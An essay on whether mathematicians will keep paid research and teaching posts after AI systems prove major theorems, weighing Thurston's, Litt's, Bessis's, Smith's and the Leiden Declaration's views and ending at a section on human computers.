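Tao also misjudged the speed. A month before the Riemann hypothesis was proved, he estimated that people and AI would prove it together around 2050, according to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研：AI让七成研究生萌生退意* (2026), a Chinese article on young mathematicians. He was right that it would be a joint effort but about 24 years off on the date. In July, forecasters expected a proof in the 2040s, and a week before the announcement they expected one in 2035, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, although many of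 them may not have updated their numbers. Claude, when asked, put the chance of a proof within forty days at 0.05%.

Some doubters were careful enough to be right. In August, Anthropic published an earlier attempt on the hypothesis, in which Claude tried 650 ideas that did not work. The number theorist James Maynard said there was "no pathway" from those approaches to the full result, according to Scientific American's *No, AI didn't just solve the thorniest problem in math*. The eventual proof does not contradict him, because Alpöge's timeline for it begins with a different result, which OpenAI released in October. Maynard had judged particular methods, while the failed predictions were mostly about what AI in general could do.

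Tsimerman thinks such predictions consistently underestimate machines, and he was sceptical when Understanding AI asked him about the latest one, that machines would be bad at building theories. Greg Burnham, who measures AI's abilities at the research group Epoch AI, complains in the same article that mathematicians comment on what the systems can do now without asking how they are likely to develop. He also says the evidence so far is consistent with AI having a limit on its ability to produce new ideas, or having no such limit.

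Ellenberg and Tsimerman are extrapolating from the same history, in which machines kept taking over parts of mathematics and mathematicians kept finding other parts to do. History alone cannot settle which of these will stop first, but the pace has changed. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to check a vast number of cases for the four colour theorem in 1976, and a program settled the Robbins problem, an old question in algebra, twenty years later. According to Liu, the machines of that era proposed no ideas and only computed faster than people. Mathematicians had decades to adjust to them, whereas only nine months separate Hairer's remark from the Riemann proof.

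A student who starts a doctorate now to learn what machines cannot do has to guess what that will be in 2032. Harder work may exist, but beginners are also finding it more difficult to prepare for it. Understanding AI points out that AI can increasingly solve the tractable problems that supervisors give students to develop their research skills.

### Machines that pose questions and build theories

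Posing questions could in principle be the last work left to mathematicians, but machines helped with it before they could prove much. In work published in 2021, mathematicians and DeepMind researchers trained a program on data about knots, and it revealed an unexpected link between two ways of describing them, one algebraic and one geometric. The mathematicians then proved a theorem about the link. Moradifam describes the program as an "intuition pump". It suggested what might be true after people had chosen where to look.

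Liu gives two recent cases that support opposite conclusions. In the first, an agent called Rethlas took just under five hours to find a counterexample to a conjecture in combinatorics about a family of polynomials. The mathematicians working with it turned the example into a general method, explained it geometrically and used it to refute a second conjecture. The agent had done only what the task required and had not connected its example to the second conjecture.

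In the second case, Alec Shelley and Henry Bosch were studying two problems, one about networks of geodesics (the curves that generalise straight lines) and one about colliding point particles. Bosch suggested that a common framework might cover both, and they gave this suggestion to Pharos, a system in which several AI agents work together like a research group. Within an hour, Pharos produced a manuscript that unified the problems under a single definition, to which people gave the name "collision systems". Claude Fable 5.1 on its own had failed to find such a definition. Shelley and Bosch then spent several days simplifying the proof with Claude's help.

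This is a small theory, and Liu, who reports it, has an interest in Pharos looking good. Still, Schneier and Rafi had not seen this kind of thing in August. Bosch contributed the hunch that a framework existed, and nobody knows whether Pharos would have looked for one without that hunch.

The Riemann proof had a similar division of labour. In his letter announcing it, quoted by Mowshowitz, Alpöge says that he set out to combine two ideas and guided Claude to the right setting, and that Claude then "far outpaced" him. He credits Claude with dozens of striking suggestions. Alpöge works for Anthropic, which gains from such praise, but he is also giving away credit for the most famous theorem of his career. Tao (2026) notes in *The mathematical sciences in an AI-enabled world* that an October report from the Academy for the Mathematical Sciences, a British body, had listed "providing key ideas"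 among the tasks for which human expertise would remain essential, but within weeks of that report Claude was providing some.

Mathematicians' position is stronger on identifying promising questions, which the same report also mentions. DeepTech reports that Shing-Tung Yau, a Fields medalist who welcomed the Riemann proof, expects telling which problems are worth studying to be the hardest human ability to replace. No machine in these cases decided unprompted that a question was worth asking and got mathematicians to take it up. That may partly reflect what companies have tried. Tao says they put solving problems first because proofs, unlike questions, are easy to check, and because there is a large literature to train on.

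### The last human task

The argument that mathematicians will move on holds only as long as producing the mathematics people want requires at least one task that machines cannot do as well and as cheaply. If no such task remains, people have no harder work to move to, even with an infinite supply of questions. Ellenberg's exception covers this case, though it must have seemed distant in 2014.

Litt's mistake shows why it is hard to tell which tasks are required. He knew what a person needs to write an excellent paper and assumed a machine would need it too. People build theories partly because they cannot hold a proof of 17 million lines in their heads. A machine that can handle such a proof may not need the theory, at least to reach the answer. So even an accurate list of what machines do badly does not show which of those things anyone has to do.

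Liu describes a "Protracted-War school" of mathematicians who accept that AI will keep improving and plan to keep finding what it does badly and adding value there. In late 2026 they could still add value, but it took few people to do so. Alpöge and Claude took about six weeks to solve a problem that had been open since 1859.

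## The case that people will still be paid to understand mathematics

In *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), the American topologist William Thurston argued that mathematicians produce human understanding and should stop measuring their progress in theorems. He had proved important theorems himself and won a Fields Medal in 1982. He observed that people who first get a computer often print out something like the first 10,000 primes, then find they have no use for the list. He thought the argument in the 1970s over Appel and Haken's computer proof of the four colour theorem arose because people who accepted the theorem still wanted to understand why it was true, and had little to do with doubts about the proof.

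If Thurston is right, the main product of mathematics is people's understanding, which would still be missing even if a machine proved everything. Mathematicians therefore would not need to find a task that machines do badly.

Thurston used the derivative from school calculus to show what he meant. One can think of it as the slope of a graph, as a speed, as the best straight-line approximation to a curve, or as what the curve looks like under an ever stronger microscope. He remembered absorbing each of these as a new idea and working to reconcile it with the others. Formal definitions tend to lose such differences, so the people who work on a subject keep much of it in their heads. One specialist can often explain the idea of a new proof to another in minutes, though the written version takes hours or days to read.

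### How Thurston emptied his own field

Thurston's evidence came from his first subject, foliations. A foliation divides a space into layers, roughly like the pages of a book. In the early 1970s France was the world centre of the theory, with an active group at Orsay, near Paris. Laudenbach and Papadopoulos (2019), in *W. P. Thurston and French mathematics*, report that Thurston solved all the major open problems in four or five years, and that the Orsay group eventually disappeared as a result.

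Thurston recalled that people began to leave the study of foliations within a couple of years. Mathematicians advised one another not to enter the field because he was "cleaning it out", and some told him, as a compliment, that he was killing it. Graduate students stopped studying the subject. He did not believe the questions had run out. In the 1976 paper that supposedly finished the field, he asked for more work, partly because his method made it hard to picture the foliations it constructed, as Laudenbach and Papadopoulos point out.

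He blamed two other things. His papers assumed background that few readers had, which kept newcomers out, and they left little for anyone else to get credit for. His colleagues wanted to understand the subject for themselves, whereas he had supposed they wanted answers. They also needed theorems left to prove, because universities and prize committees reward theorems.

When he moved on to three-dimensional spaces, he worked differently. He sent notes to a mailing list that grew to about 1,200 people, concentrated on explaining how he thought, and was slow to publish proofs he already had. Others found proofs of their own, and the subject thrived.

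The contrast is suggestive, but it rests on two fields, which also differed in another way. Three-dimensional topology still had its biggest open problem, Thurston's conjecture about the geometry of these spaces, until Perelman proved it in 2002. That problem may have kept people in the field as much as the explanations did, and AI companies have shown no sign of leaving famous problems alone for a field's sake. People who left foliations could also move to another branch of mathematics, as Thurston did, but mathematicians would have nowhere to move if machines solved the open problems in every branch at about the same time.

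Something similar has already happened in formal proof. When the company Math Inc. finished the Lean version of Viazovska's sphere-packing theorem, it left about 200,000 lines of code that others could not easily build on and would earn little credit for tidying. *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) reports that Patrick Massot, an expert on formalised mathematics, predicted that AI companies would turn the area into a "giant radioactive wasteland" and advised young people to choose less shiny projects.

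### A library of every proof

In February 2026 Daniel Litt imagined a library in which superintelligent machines had shelved every possible proof. Mathematicians could read anything there but could never write a new proof. He wrote that visiting mathematicians would be "unbelievably excited" and get straight to work. His own job would not change at all, he said, because it already consists of trying to understand things (essay described in Scientific American).

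In *A beginning for mathematics*, Litt (2026) sees more need for mathematicians than ever, "if we value human understanding", even if a machine can explain its proofs beautifully, knows what people find interesting and asks good questions of its own. His reason is that the machine's answers do not by themselves make anyone understand the mathematics. He therefore advises mathematicians not to specialise in whatever the models currently do badly. Universities adapt much more slowly than models improve, so models would probably master the speciality before universities created jobs in it.

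David Bessis, who left research mathematics to found a machine-learning company, thinks the hard part of mathematics is finding the right definitions, not proving theorems. Once he had found the right definitions for one of his best results, the proof took only a few pages of ordinary algebra. He never submitted that paper to a journal, but he made his name by using one of its definitions to settle a classical conjecture. He now calls the David who solved the conjecture a "social parasite" on the David who wrote the definitions. He also quotes the Fields medalist Peter Scholze, who said that the difficulty in writing one of his major works lay mostly in the definitions, not the proofs.

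The profession rewarded theorems anyway, because they were hard to fake. Anyone who solved a famous conjecture had almost certainly thought of something new on the way. Machines have broken that connection, since they can produce a proof without anyone gaining a new idea. But definitions aren't safe from machines just because people find them difficult. Pharos took less than an hour to find a definition that unified two problems. So Bessis's case, like Litt's, has to rest on who ends up understanding the mathematics, not on which part of the work is hard.

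Collas, who holds that nobody buys understanding directly, divides mathematics in much the same way. He calls theorems, proofs and counterexamples the "residue" of the work. They can be counted, any trained mathematician can reproduce them, and machines are driving their cost towards zero. But each reader has to rebuild the understanding from them.

Not every mathematician sees the subject this way. *As Thurston Says*, a paper on mathematics education, criticises drawing general conclusions from quotations by famous mathematicians, with Thurston's essay as its main case. It also reviews studies in which mathematicians' opinions about their own practice differ and shift. Still, most mathematicians seem to think that funders want to hear about understanding. Michael Harris reports in the *Boston Review* that in one year nine out of ten grant proposals from his department to the National Science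 Foundation used the word "understand" in the abstract.

### Valuing understanding and paying for it

Mathematicians could lose their salaries even if all of this is true. Nobody can understand a theorem for someone else, but the same is true of enjoying a novel, and very few people earn a living by reading novels. Bessis points out that people still go to the gym although industrial robots are far stronger than they are. But gym members pay the trainers to help them exercise. If mathematics went the same way, a few people might make a living by teaching it while everyone else paid to learn.

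Bessis does not expect money to follow value, at least for some years. He wrote in April, "Students will desert. Money will dry up." His worst case was an AI company producing a two-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis a year later. Mathematicians would complain that nobody could understand it, and the public would reply that nobody outside mathematics understood the old proofs either. The real proof arrived seven months later and ran to 17 million lines. The public's reply is still hard to answer, because a taxpayer cannot see any difference between a theorem that forty specialists understand and one that nobody does.

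Shalit (2026) writes more bluntly in *What's not new* that nobody cares about a typical pure mathematician's work, and that some of the most celebrated results matter only to a handful of other mathematicians. This was so before AI. It is somewhat reassuring, since people who never wanted the results have no reason to replace mathematicians with something cheaper, though they weren't asking for the understanding either.

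Universities might also keep paying mathematicians to produce papers rather than understanding. In *The End of Mathematics*, an August talk at an OpenAI summit, Litt (2026) describes a future in which machines surpass people but mathematical progress stalls. Universities still reward papers, so mathematicians ask a model to choose conjectures, prove them and write up the results. Each mathematician can produce several short papers a day, which hardly anybody reads, even the people named as authors. Litt offers this as a warning rather than a forecast, but parts of it have begun. Three groups produced very similar proofs of the same conjecture almost simultaneously, and two disclosed that AI had found theirs. Several colleagues told Litt that they no longer discuss unfinished work because models can almost reconstruct a paper from a few key ideas.

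So the value of mathematical understanding will keep people employed only if someone is willing to pay for it. Thurston, Litt and Bessis mainly address other mathematicians, but Akshay Venkatesh, another Fields medalist, writes that reasoning machines will change what mathematics is, and that mathematicians must renegotiate this among themselves and with society.

### What American mathematicians cost

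The economist Noah Smith thinks society will keep paying people to understand mathematics because it costs so little. In Noahpinion's *The end of the age of heroes*, written the week of OpenAI's ten solutions, he predicts that mathematicians will keep their jobs even if AI can do everything they do today. He puts the salaries of all academic mathematicians in the United States at "maybe $4-5 billion" a year, about what Americans spend on Halloween candy. He says that few of them do frontier research, and that there was never much demand for the results apart from some cryptography and the occasional use in physics. Smith concludes that the country already employs most mathematicians because it thinks human understanding of mathematics is worth having. He expects AI to make the country richer, and the country to go on paying "professional math-understanders".

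His sum roughly matches official figures. Multiplying the 47,670 college mathematics teachers by their median pay of $79,940 gives $3.8 billion. The real total is probably somewhat higher, because the best-paid professors pull the average above the median and benefits such as health insurance would add more. The total comes to roughly $12 a year for each American. The researchers among them cost less. If the 14,550 in tenured or tenure-track posts at four-year institutions earn $105,000 each, the median there across science and engineering, their salaries come to $1.5 billion, which also pays for their teaching.

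But Smith's explanation of who pays mathematicians, and why, doesn't fit his own description of the job. If most academic mathematicians work mainly as teachers, their salaries show that students and legislatures want mathematics taught, but are little evidence of what anyone would pay for research-level understanding. Universities have paid for that understanding because they prefer to hire researchers to teach calculus, but they could hire mathematicians mainly to teach, as junior colleges already do.

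Low cost also gives mathematicians little protection when a government wants to cut spending. Dismissing them would save little, but it would upset few voters. Häggström's doubt about whether taxpayers would fund mathematics as an art applies here too.

In Noahpinion, Smith accepts half of the hobby argument. He expects proving theorems without help to become a hobby or a sport, just as woodworking and sprinting survived after machines outdid people at them. But he disagrees with Häggström that the job consists of proving. He says a teenager may be able to get a machine to solve a famous problem but won't understand the answer, so people who do understand it will keep some prestige.

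### Why a university might keep paying

In October 2026, Pavel Etingof and Slava Gerovitch of MIT conceded that nobody can make a meaningful long-term prediction, but argued that mathematicians are better placed than many other intellectual workers.

Two of their reasons concern existing sources of funding. Students have had excellent textbooks and recorded lectures online for years, yet universities still teach them in person, and education changes slowly. Donors have also endowed a noticeable share of mathematics posts, and universities generally cannot spend those gifts on anything else. Endowments mostly help rich universities, however, and a public university that depends on tuition and a state budget has much less of this protection.

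They also say that mathematicians will find more work in applications, including AI safety, and that people who leave academia with a mathematics doctorate have always found good jobs. Those jobs are mostly knowledge work, though, and machines may compete for them too. Their cultural argument, that only people can interpret mathematics as part of human culture, is another claim about value, and it doesn't establish how many people would be paid to do this.

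Etingof and Gerovitch's comparison with a fire department is more useful, because it gives a government a reason to pay mathematicians that does not depend on students or on anyone's love of the subject. They argue that a country should maintain mathematicians as it maintains firefighters, because nobody knows which expertise society will need, expertise takes years to build, and people lose it unless they keep using it. Collas reaches a similar conclusion. He says a country that stops training people who can read what the machines write has outsourced far more than its computing. His argument relies on what economists call absorptive capacity, the ability to use knowledge that others have produced, which an organisation acquires only by doing research itself.

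The comparison has limits, because towns see fires regularly and can judge how many firefighters they need. A finance ministry would see the value of a reserve of mathematicians only when machines failed or nobody could trust the companies that own them, which might not happen for a long time. The reserve could also be quite small.

Collas mentions one case of paying for something close to understanding. AI companies have reportedly found that published mathematics makes poor training material, even after people have reworked it for other readers, and have commissioned new texts from mathematicians. But they are buying these explanations to train models that can explain the subject later.

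### Hiring people for what they understand

If mathematicians are to be paid for understanding, universities need a way to recognise it, and a list of publications no longer provides one. Etingof and Gerovitch propose that hiring committees rely on talks, interviews, long conversations and letters from people who know the candidate well. A theorem proved with a lot of AI help should count as much as one proved without, because the committee should be judging the mathematician, not where the theorem came from.

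They would change doctoral training in the same direction. Students would read widely before specialising, go to more seminars, explain mathematics at the blackboard and take oral examinations. They would still solve problems as practice. A thesis could be original in its questions or in the connections it draws, and would not need to prove a new result.

They also describe a small laboratory, which they would judge by how much its members grow as well as by the mathematics those members produce. A teacher and several students who share a background discuss a question while the students take notes. The teacher then asks an AI system to respond to the notes. The group divides up the response, checks it and discusses it, then writes up what it has learned in a shared document, which it revises with comments from colleagues and from AI.

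These changes would remove the reward for the unread papers in Litt's scenario, but they would also have drawbacks. Bessis, who dislikes the old rules, admits that judging people by their theorems reduced arbitrariness and helped to protect mathematics from nepotism. An outsider with a great theorem could get a job without having to win anyone over personally. A committee that decides by conversation depends more on its own taste, and it can talk at length with only a few candidates. A better way of choosing mathematicians would also change only who gets the posts, not how many there are, which still depends largely on teaching.

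### Machines that explain

Universities employ mathematicians mainly to teach undergraduates. In *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, the mathematician Matt Baker therefore expects good teaching and clear writing to matter more than before, and doubts that research ability alone will be enough. He also argues that people who devote their lives to mathematics will remain its best teachers.

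That last claim is open to doubt. A reader of *the fall of the theorem economy* on LessWrong objected that superhuman machines could probably explain their own results to people, up to the limit of what people can absorb. Mathematicians already use language models in this way. *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)* (Idrissi, 2026) describes asking models to explain unfamiliar mathematics, and making progress on notes filed for years under "for later". The models still need considerable supervision. Idrissi asks two or three other models to attack a promising argument, then also reads it critically, because models do not make their mistakes independently. This checking takes expertise that an associate professor has but a first-year student usually lacks.

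Machines can reduce the demand for teachers even if they don't teach well. Ashvin Swaminathan, a postdoctoral fellow at Harvard whom Bessis quotes, has seen a sharp drop in tutoring requests and office-hours attendance. Students do very well on homework and far worse in exams. Swaminathan blames AI and doubts that teaching can support research mathematicians, since a degree may soon be worthless if students let machines do their work. This is one person's impression, and poor exam results might persuade universities to provide more human teaching. But teaching posts depend on enrolment, which depends on what students think a degree will get them.

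Thurston gives a reason to expect some students to keep coming. He wrote that most mathematicians do not like to be lonely, and that they struggle to stay excited about a subject without colleagues who share the excitement, even when their own work is going well. A student who can ask an AI tutor questions at any hour may still want to sit in a room with other people who care about the answers. Thurston's experience of explaining proofs favours the machine, however. He found that parts of a proof he could explain to topologists in two minutes needed an hour's lecture for analysts, and vice versa, whereas a program can adapt its explanation to each listener at almost no cost.

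### How many people it takes

A society that insisted on human understanding might still employ few people to provide it. One good explanation can serve everyone who needs it, and a single author wrote the notes that went to Thurston's 1,200 correspondents. Smith says that what will matter is that "some human" understands what AI has discovered. By that standard, one or two specialists for each result would be enough. If each of the 722 manuscripts OpenAI released in October took one mathematician a full year to digest, the work would occupy about 5% of the tenured and tenure-track mathematicians at American four-year institutions. The companies will release more, and the Riemann proof alone could keep a team busy for years, but somebody would have to decide that each result was worth paying a person to understand.

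Thurston's experience suggests that one or two people are too few to keep a field's understanding alive. Seminars around the world used his notes, and participants in some told him they had spent three weeks on the details of a single section. He thought a group of mathematicians could keep a set of ideas alive for years, but newcomers who learned from the written record tended to pick up the formal machinery and miss the thinking behind it. Two decades after the exodus from foliations, he believed few people understood nearly as much as the field had known at its height, though the papers were all still available. On this view, each branch of mathematics needs enough people to talk to one another and train successors. That might come to thousands worldwide, though not necessarily as many as universities employ now.

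Smith avoids the question of how many mathematicians the United States will need, because he expects the country to keep its mathematicians whether or not it needs them all. It can afford to do this because it has fewer than 50,000 college mathematics teachers. Doing the same for programmers, lawyers and office workers would take a sizeable part of the national income.

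## The case that the profession survives only if it is defended

Some people, most of them mathematicians, expect mathematicians' posts to disappear unless departments, funders and AI companies decide to keep them. They accept that the machines are good, but think people still choose whom universities hire, what governments fund and on what terms companies use mathematicians' work. Terence Tao says that mathematicians need not "passively accept changes" from outside (New Scientist, quoted in Math Scholar's *Mathematicians address artificial intelligence*, 2026). Noah Smith, by contrast, expects the United States to keep its mathematicians without anyone having to defend them.

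### The Leiden Declaration

In September 2025 about sixty mathematicians, computer scientists, philosophers, historians and social scientists met in Leiden to discuss the mechanisation of mathematics. Sixteen people then spent eight months writing a statement of principles, the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026), which they published on 2 June 2026. The International Mathematical Union endorsed it, and more than 3,000 people had signed it by late July.

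The group starts from five values. A proof should make its conclusion certain and show why it is true. Named people should take credit for a result and answer for its correctness. Anyone should in principle be able to check an argument without proprietary knowledge or equipment. Mathematicians should judge work by shared standards of depth, difficulty and significance. They should also choose their own directions of research, because doing so builds the expert judgement that the subject relies on.

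The group sees a threat to each value. Machines produce plausible arguments that referees struggle to tell from correct ones, and models trained on published papers repeat people's ideas without citing them. Universities and funders may reward the use of AI for its own sake, which would disadvantage researchers who can't get the tools or who object to the companies that own them. Companies announce results in press releases, often with no paper to evaluate. Researchers may choose questions because machines can answer them, whether or not the questions matter.

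Under the resulting recommendations, mathematicians should disclose their tools, take responsibility for everything they publish, credit only people as authors and consider whether to use a given system at all. Professional societies should write rules for publishing, oppose the use of papers as training data without consent, and get legal help for members who work with companies. Governments should regulate the industry, pay for public computing and consult experts instead of believing "the hype". Companies should let their mathematicians speak openly about company policy.

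None of these recommendations concerns how many mathematicians universities employ. Alper and colleagues mention underfunding and insecure academic jobs only to explain why some colleagues have accepted the companies' offers. Bachman, in *The Leiden Declaration*, calls the text essentially an affirmation of long-established norms, which seems fair. Such norms can govern how mathematicians behave towards one another, but they do little to stop a government from cutting mathematics funding.

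### Who owns the tools and who trains the experts

Michael Harris, a number theorist at Columbia University and one of the sixteen, wrote about the financial motives of AI companies in "Knowledge Collapse", his June essay in the Boston Review. He considers mathematics a rare surviving example of unalienated labour, work that people direct themselves and do because they like it. It is also a gift economy, in which mathematicians publish what they find instead of keeping trade secrets. He argues that AI companies, by contrast, see mathematics as a step towards a general reasoning machine they can sell, and that a famous theorem attracts investors.

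Harris calculates that the market value of the mathematical AI ventures would pay for 200 doctoral students a year for 500 years. Cuts to American graduate programmes had removed about 200 places that year. The comparison is a little unfair, because market value reflects what investors hope to earn and isn't money that could be spent on students.

His more telling example comes from his own department, where in January a firm called Handshake AI offered professors $185 to $400 an hour, for about ten hours a week, to help train a model to read and summarise research papers. Even at the lowest rate they would earn $1,850 a week, more than the roughly $1,540 that the median American college mathematics teacher earns for a full week. The firm that commissioned the work would own the results. Harris calls this alienated labour. It is also cheap for the firm, because universities had already paid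 for the decades in which those professors became experts.

Universities pay for mathematical expertise, while AI companies capture much of its commercial value. Commelin, Jamnik and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shaping the Future of Mathematics in the Age of AI* that for-profit companies own the most advanced systems. Universities pay the people who train new mathematicians, judge whether a result matters and write the papers that the models learn from. Academics and volunteers also built much of the formal library that companies use to check and train their models. A company that paid to train more mathematicians would also help its competitors, so each company has a reason to leave that expense to universities.

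Gamburd (2026), in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, compares the open literature to common land that the AI companies are enclosing. The comparison is imperfect, since a theorem remains available to everyone after a machine has learned from it. The first consequence Gamburd expects is that mathematicians may start to guard their work. This doesn't depend on the comparison, and several of Daniel Litt's colleagues already keep unfinished ideas to themselves. Gamburd's deeper worry is that machines will produce proofs no human can understand.

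Harris took his title from a model by the economists Daron Acemoglu, Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar. MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026) explains that, in the model, AI gives people good advice about their own situation, so they put less effort into learning and the knowledge their community shares shrinks. In the extreme case, all human knowledge disappears. The model is theoretical and does not estimate how likely any of this is. But it suggests why leaving learning to individual choice may fail, since each person who stops learning saves effort while the whole community bears the loss.

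Commelin and colleagues want academics to build open systems that the community controls, so that mathematics depends less on any single company. Based on Collas's estimate of what a leading model costs and how long it lasts, keeping up with the best commercial models would cost between $400 million and $1 billion a year, compared with about $1.5 billion for the salaries of all tenured and tenure-track mathematicians at American four-year institutions. A public model on that scale would make sense only if other sciences shared it. Smaller tools are affordable, and Harris mentions one mathematical paper that relied on a hundred-line program running on a laptop.

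### Posts for mathematicians who avoid AI

Max Weinreich, who works on algebraic dynamics at Baruch College, goes much further than the Leiden group. In *The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), he argues for total opposition to the use of AI in mathematics. He wrote the first draft in the last week of July, after an experiment by Ronnie Cheng and two colleagues. Cheng had finished a specialised combinatorics paper and, before releasing it, gave the same project to an AI system called Danus. Without access to Cheng's paper, Danus wrote its own, with an equivalent proof.

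Weinreich argues that a paper certifies that its author has practised mathematics and understood a piece of it completely, which a machine-written paper cannot do. He doubts that studying such papers can replace writing, because people understand best what they have written up themselves. He compares the mathematician of the AI future to a novice who plays two chess grandmasters at once and passes each one's moves to the other. The novice is sure to win one game or draw both, but neither result would mean anything. He thinks politicians and universities will find it hard to see "why a human should be paid to prompt a computer".

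He therefore wants departments to reserve some posts for mathematicians who avoid AI, give more weight in promotion to papers produced without AI, restrict students' use of AI, and spend more on seminars and conferences. He also wants funders to offer grants and prizes for "natural mathematics", and journals to let anyone who shows full command of a paper become its co-owner, even years after publication. He admits that checking this would take an immense amount of time, but says he looks forward to doing it.

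About 150 mathematicians wrote to Weinreich, and on 9 September more than a hundred people launched the Association for Human Mathematics, which had about 700 members later that month. Tasmin Chu, a graduate student at Caltech, has called for a moratorium on asking language models to prove new theorems, according to Silicon Reckoner's *News, rumors, gossip*. Milder positions attract far more people. On 11 September a group of Fields Medalists published a statement about a "severe misalignment" between the companies and mathematicians, and 8,000 people endorsed it within weeks.

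Reserved posts would be hard to police, for the same reason that correspondence chess had to admit programs. A department could rely on trust and on long conversations with candidates, and many mathematicians would probably keep their word. Money is a harder problem, because reserving posts changes who gets them without adding any, and a dean who is cutting the department could cut the reserved posts too. Weinreich himself hopes only that these measures will let human mathematicians "at least persist as a minority".

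### The White House and "legacy institutions"

On 21 July, seven weeks after the Leiden Declaration, the American president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, published *Science: A New Golden Age*, a plan for reorganising federal research. Kratsios (2026) wants agencies to put individual scientists ahead of "legacy institutions", and to fund start-ups, independent institutes and small temporary teams as well as universities. Most of his complaints are about paperwork, cautious review panels and the overheads that universities charge on grants. The last chapter presents AI in mathematics as a glimpse of how other sciences might work.

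His main example is a project to formalise the prime number theorem, which describes how primes thin out among larger numbers. More than twenty people worked on it for eighteen months and got stuck. A start-up using AI then finished it in three weeks. Kratsios repeats a suggestion that mathematicians may become architects of industrialised systems instead of solitary artisans. He thinks the profession could grow to include people who plan proofs, contribute specialised knowledge or direct AI tools.

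So he does not propose cutting mathematics. But he argues that traditional academic departments were not built to switch quickly between exploration and engineering, as AI-based science requires, and that the most capable AI is in private laboratories. Those are reasons to send money elsewhere, and mathematics is his best example of AI's success.

McKenzie (2026), in *White House Calls for Science Funding Shake-Up*, reports that an accompanying memo told agencies to build the administration's priorities into their 2028 budget requests and to produce plans within 90 days. Physics World's *Critics deride US administration's golden age of science report* quotes Shobita Parthasarathy, a policy scholar at the University of Michigan, who says the administration wants to destroy universities. Kratsios also favours portable fellowships for graduate students and long grants to promising individuals,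 which could suit mathematicians because they need little equipment. Congress sets the budgets and may ignore him. If it cuts grants to universities, tenured mathematicians will lose some summer pay, while postdoctoral researchers and students on the same grants may lose their places.

### Gowers's reasons for not signing

Timothy Gowers attended the Leiden workshop but did not sign the Declaration. In *Thoughts about the Leiden Declaration*, he says he is glad it exists but is less certain than its authors in several places, above all about whether results must belong to people. He imagines machines that solve open problems, check their own proofs formally and explain them as well as anyone could want, so that nobody would be left to take credit or responsibility. He would be sad to lose the pleasure of a long struggle with a problem, but he hesitates to resist the change on those grounds,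 because that would mean insisting on a far slower method for the sake of a tiny fraction of the world's population. He thinks people might get used to theorems without owners, just as they accept that most stars have no names.

He also finds the objection to training machines on mathematicians' papers less simple than it looks, because mathematicians put nearly all their papers online before submitting them to a journal and are delighted when a person learns from them. And if a flood of AI papers brought down the current journal system, he would welcome it.

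Gowers does want to defend the community of people who understand mathematics, which he fears could die out. To preserve it, he would give up some of the ownership that the Declaration protects. If one person gets a model to solve a famous problem and another digests and explains the solution, he thinks the explainer should get most of the credit. But he also asks why a later model couldn't write the explanation too, and he has no confident answer.

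Gowers is less worried than the Leiden group about companies taking over the research agenda. He observes that when mathematicians say a model can do one thing but not another, the companies try to make it do the other. In September he joined eight colleagues in an advisory group that has since helped OpenAI plan the release of results. Mathematicians' influence depends on the companies wanting their approval, and the companies may want it less now that they have solved several of the most famous problems.

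### Barak's reply and the history of paying mathematicians

Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who has worked at OpenAI, replied to Weinreich in August with *Math after AI*, on the blog Windows on Theory. He grants that Weinreich's position suits mathematics seen as an art. But he argues that Archimedes, Newton, Gauss and von Neumann also cared about applications, and that anyone who does cannot refuse to use a discovery because a machine helped make it. Barak therefore doubts that AI-free mathematics can survive as an academic field. He also notices that Weinreich doesn't say whether an AI-free paper could cite a result that used AI. A ban on such citations would cut AI-free mathematicians off from the subject as more of the literature involves machines, but without a ban they would still depend on machines indirectly.

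The objection is a strong one against expecting all mathematicians to work without AI, but it applies less to a department that uses AI and reserves two posts for people who don't.

Barak still expects mathematicians to be needed, partly as teachers. He also recalls G. H. Hardy's 1940 remark that nobody had found a warlike use for number theory, which later became the basis of public-key cryptography. Such uses can take decades to appear, so if machines chose research on their own, nobody could quickly tell whether they were choosing as well as curious people do. That gives governments a practical reason to keep some people doing mathematics, though not necessarily as many as now.

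He is also relaxed about salaries because the way mathematicians earn a living has changed before. Archimedes advised a king, the Abbasid caliphs supported al-Khwarizmi, and the Medici supported Galileo. Medieval universities mostly taught. States began to pay for pure research only with the royal academies and research universities that appeared from the seventeenth century onwards. Fermat earned his living as a lawyer, and Newton ran the Royal Mint. Gamburd quotes the mathematician André Weil, who wrote that before the late seventeenth century mathematics had seldom given its practitioners "honorable employment".

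This history makes it likely that mathematics will outlive the institutions that now fund it. It gives less reason for optimism about jobs, since kings and academies supported few people compared with modern universities. Funding also affected what mathematicians shared. In sixteenth-century Italy, mathematicians won posts by beating rivals in equation-solving contests, so they kept their methods secret. Tartaglia told Cardano how to solve the cubic only after Cardano swore not to reveal it. Academies and journals later rewarded people for publishing. AI companies publish many of their theorems but keep much of their training methods secret, so if the profession came to work for them, mathematicians might again keep some of their methods secret.

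### Where the four cases divide

The hobby argument and the arguments for harder work, paid understanding and defending the profession lead to different answers to four questions.

1. **Will any task stay human?** Borretti says no, and Ellenberg's prediction of harder work fails if he is right. Litt could accept that answer, because a machine's understanding does not give a person any. Weinreich already grants that machines can write whole papers, and thinks departments can still choose to employ people.
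2. **What are funders buying?** If they want results, Häggström is probably right that they will buy them from machines. If they want teaching, most posts are safe for as long as students want human teachers. If they want understanding, or a reserve of experts, they may need far fewer people. Universities have never had to say which, because one salary covers everything.
3. **Is earlier automation a guide?** Ellenberg points out that mathematicians found other work whenever machines took over a kind of calculation. Human computers had a whole occupation to lose, and it disappeared. Both sides can claim the same history until someone looks at what happened to those people.
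4. **Will young people still enter?** Bessis expects students to desert the subject, while Litt thinks it could grow enormously if universities adapt. Reserved posts and loyal funders are no use without candidates. A doctorate takes about six years, so a country that lost several intakes of students could not quickly replace them, whatever it was then willing to pay.

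## What happened to human computers

For more than two centuries, navies, observatories, insurers and armies paid human computers to do arithmetic, until electronic machines ended the occupation in the decades after the Second World War. Astronomers were the first to need computers in groups. David Alan Grier's book about the occupation starts with the appearance of Halley's comet in 1758, according to MAA's review, *When Computers Were Human*. The first groups calculated the orbits of heavenly bodies and navigation tables for sailors.

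### Prony's logarithm factory

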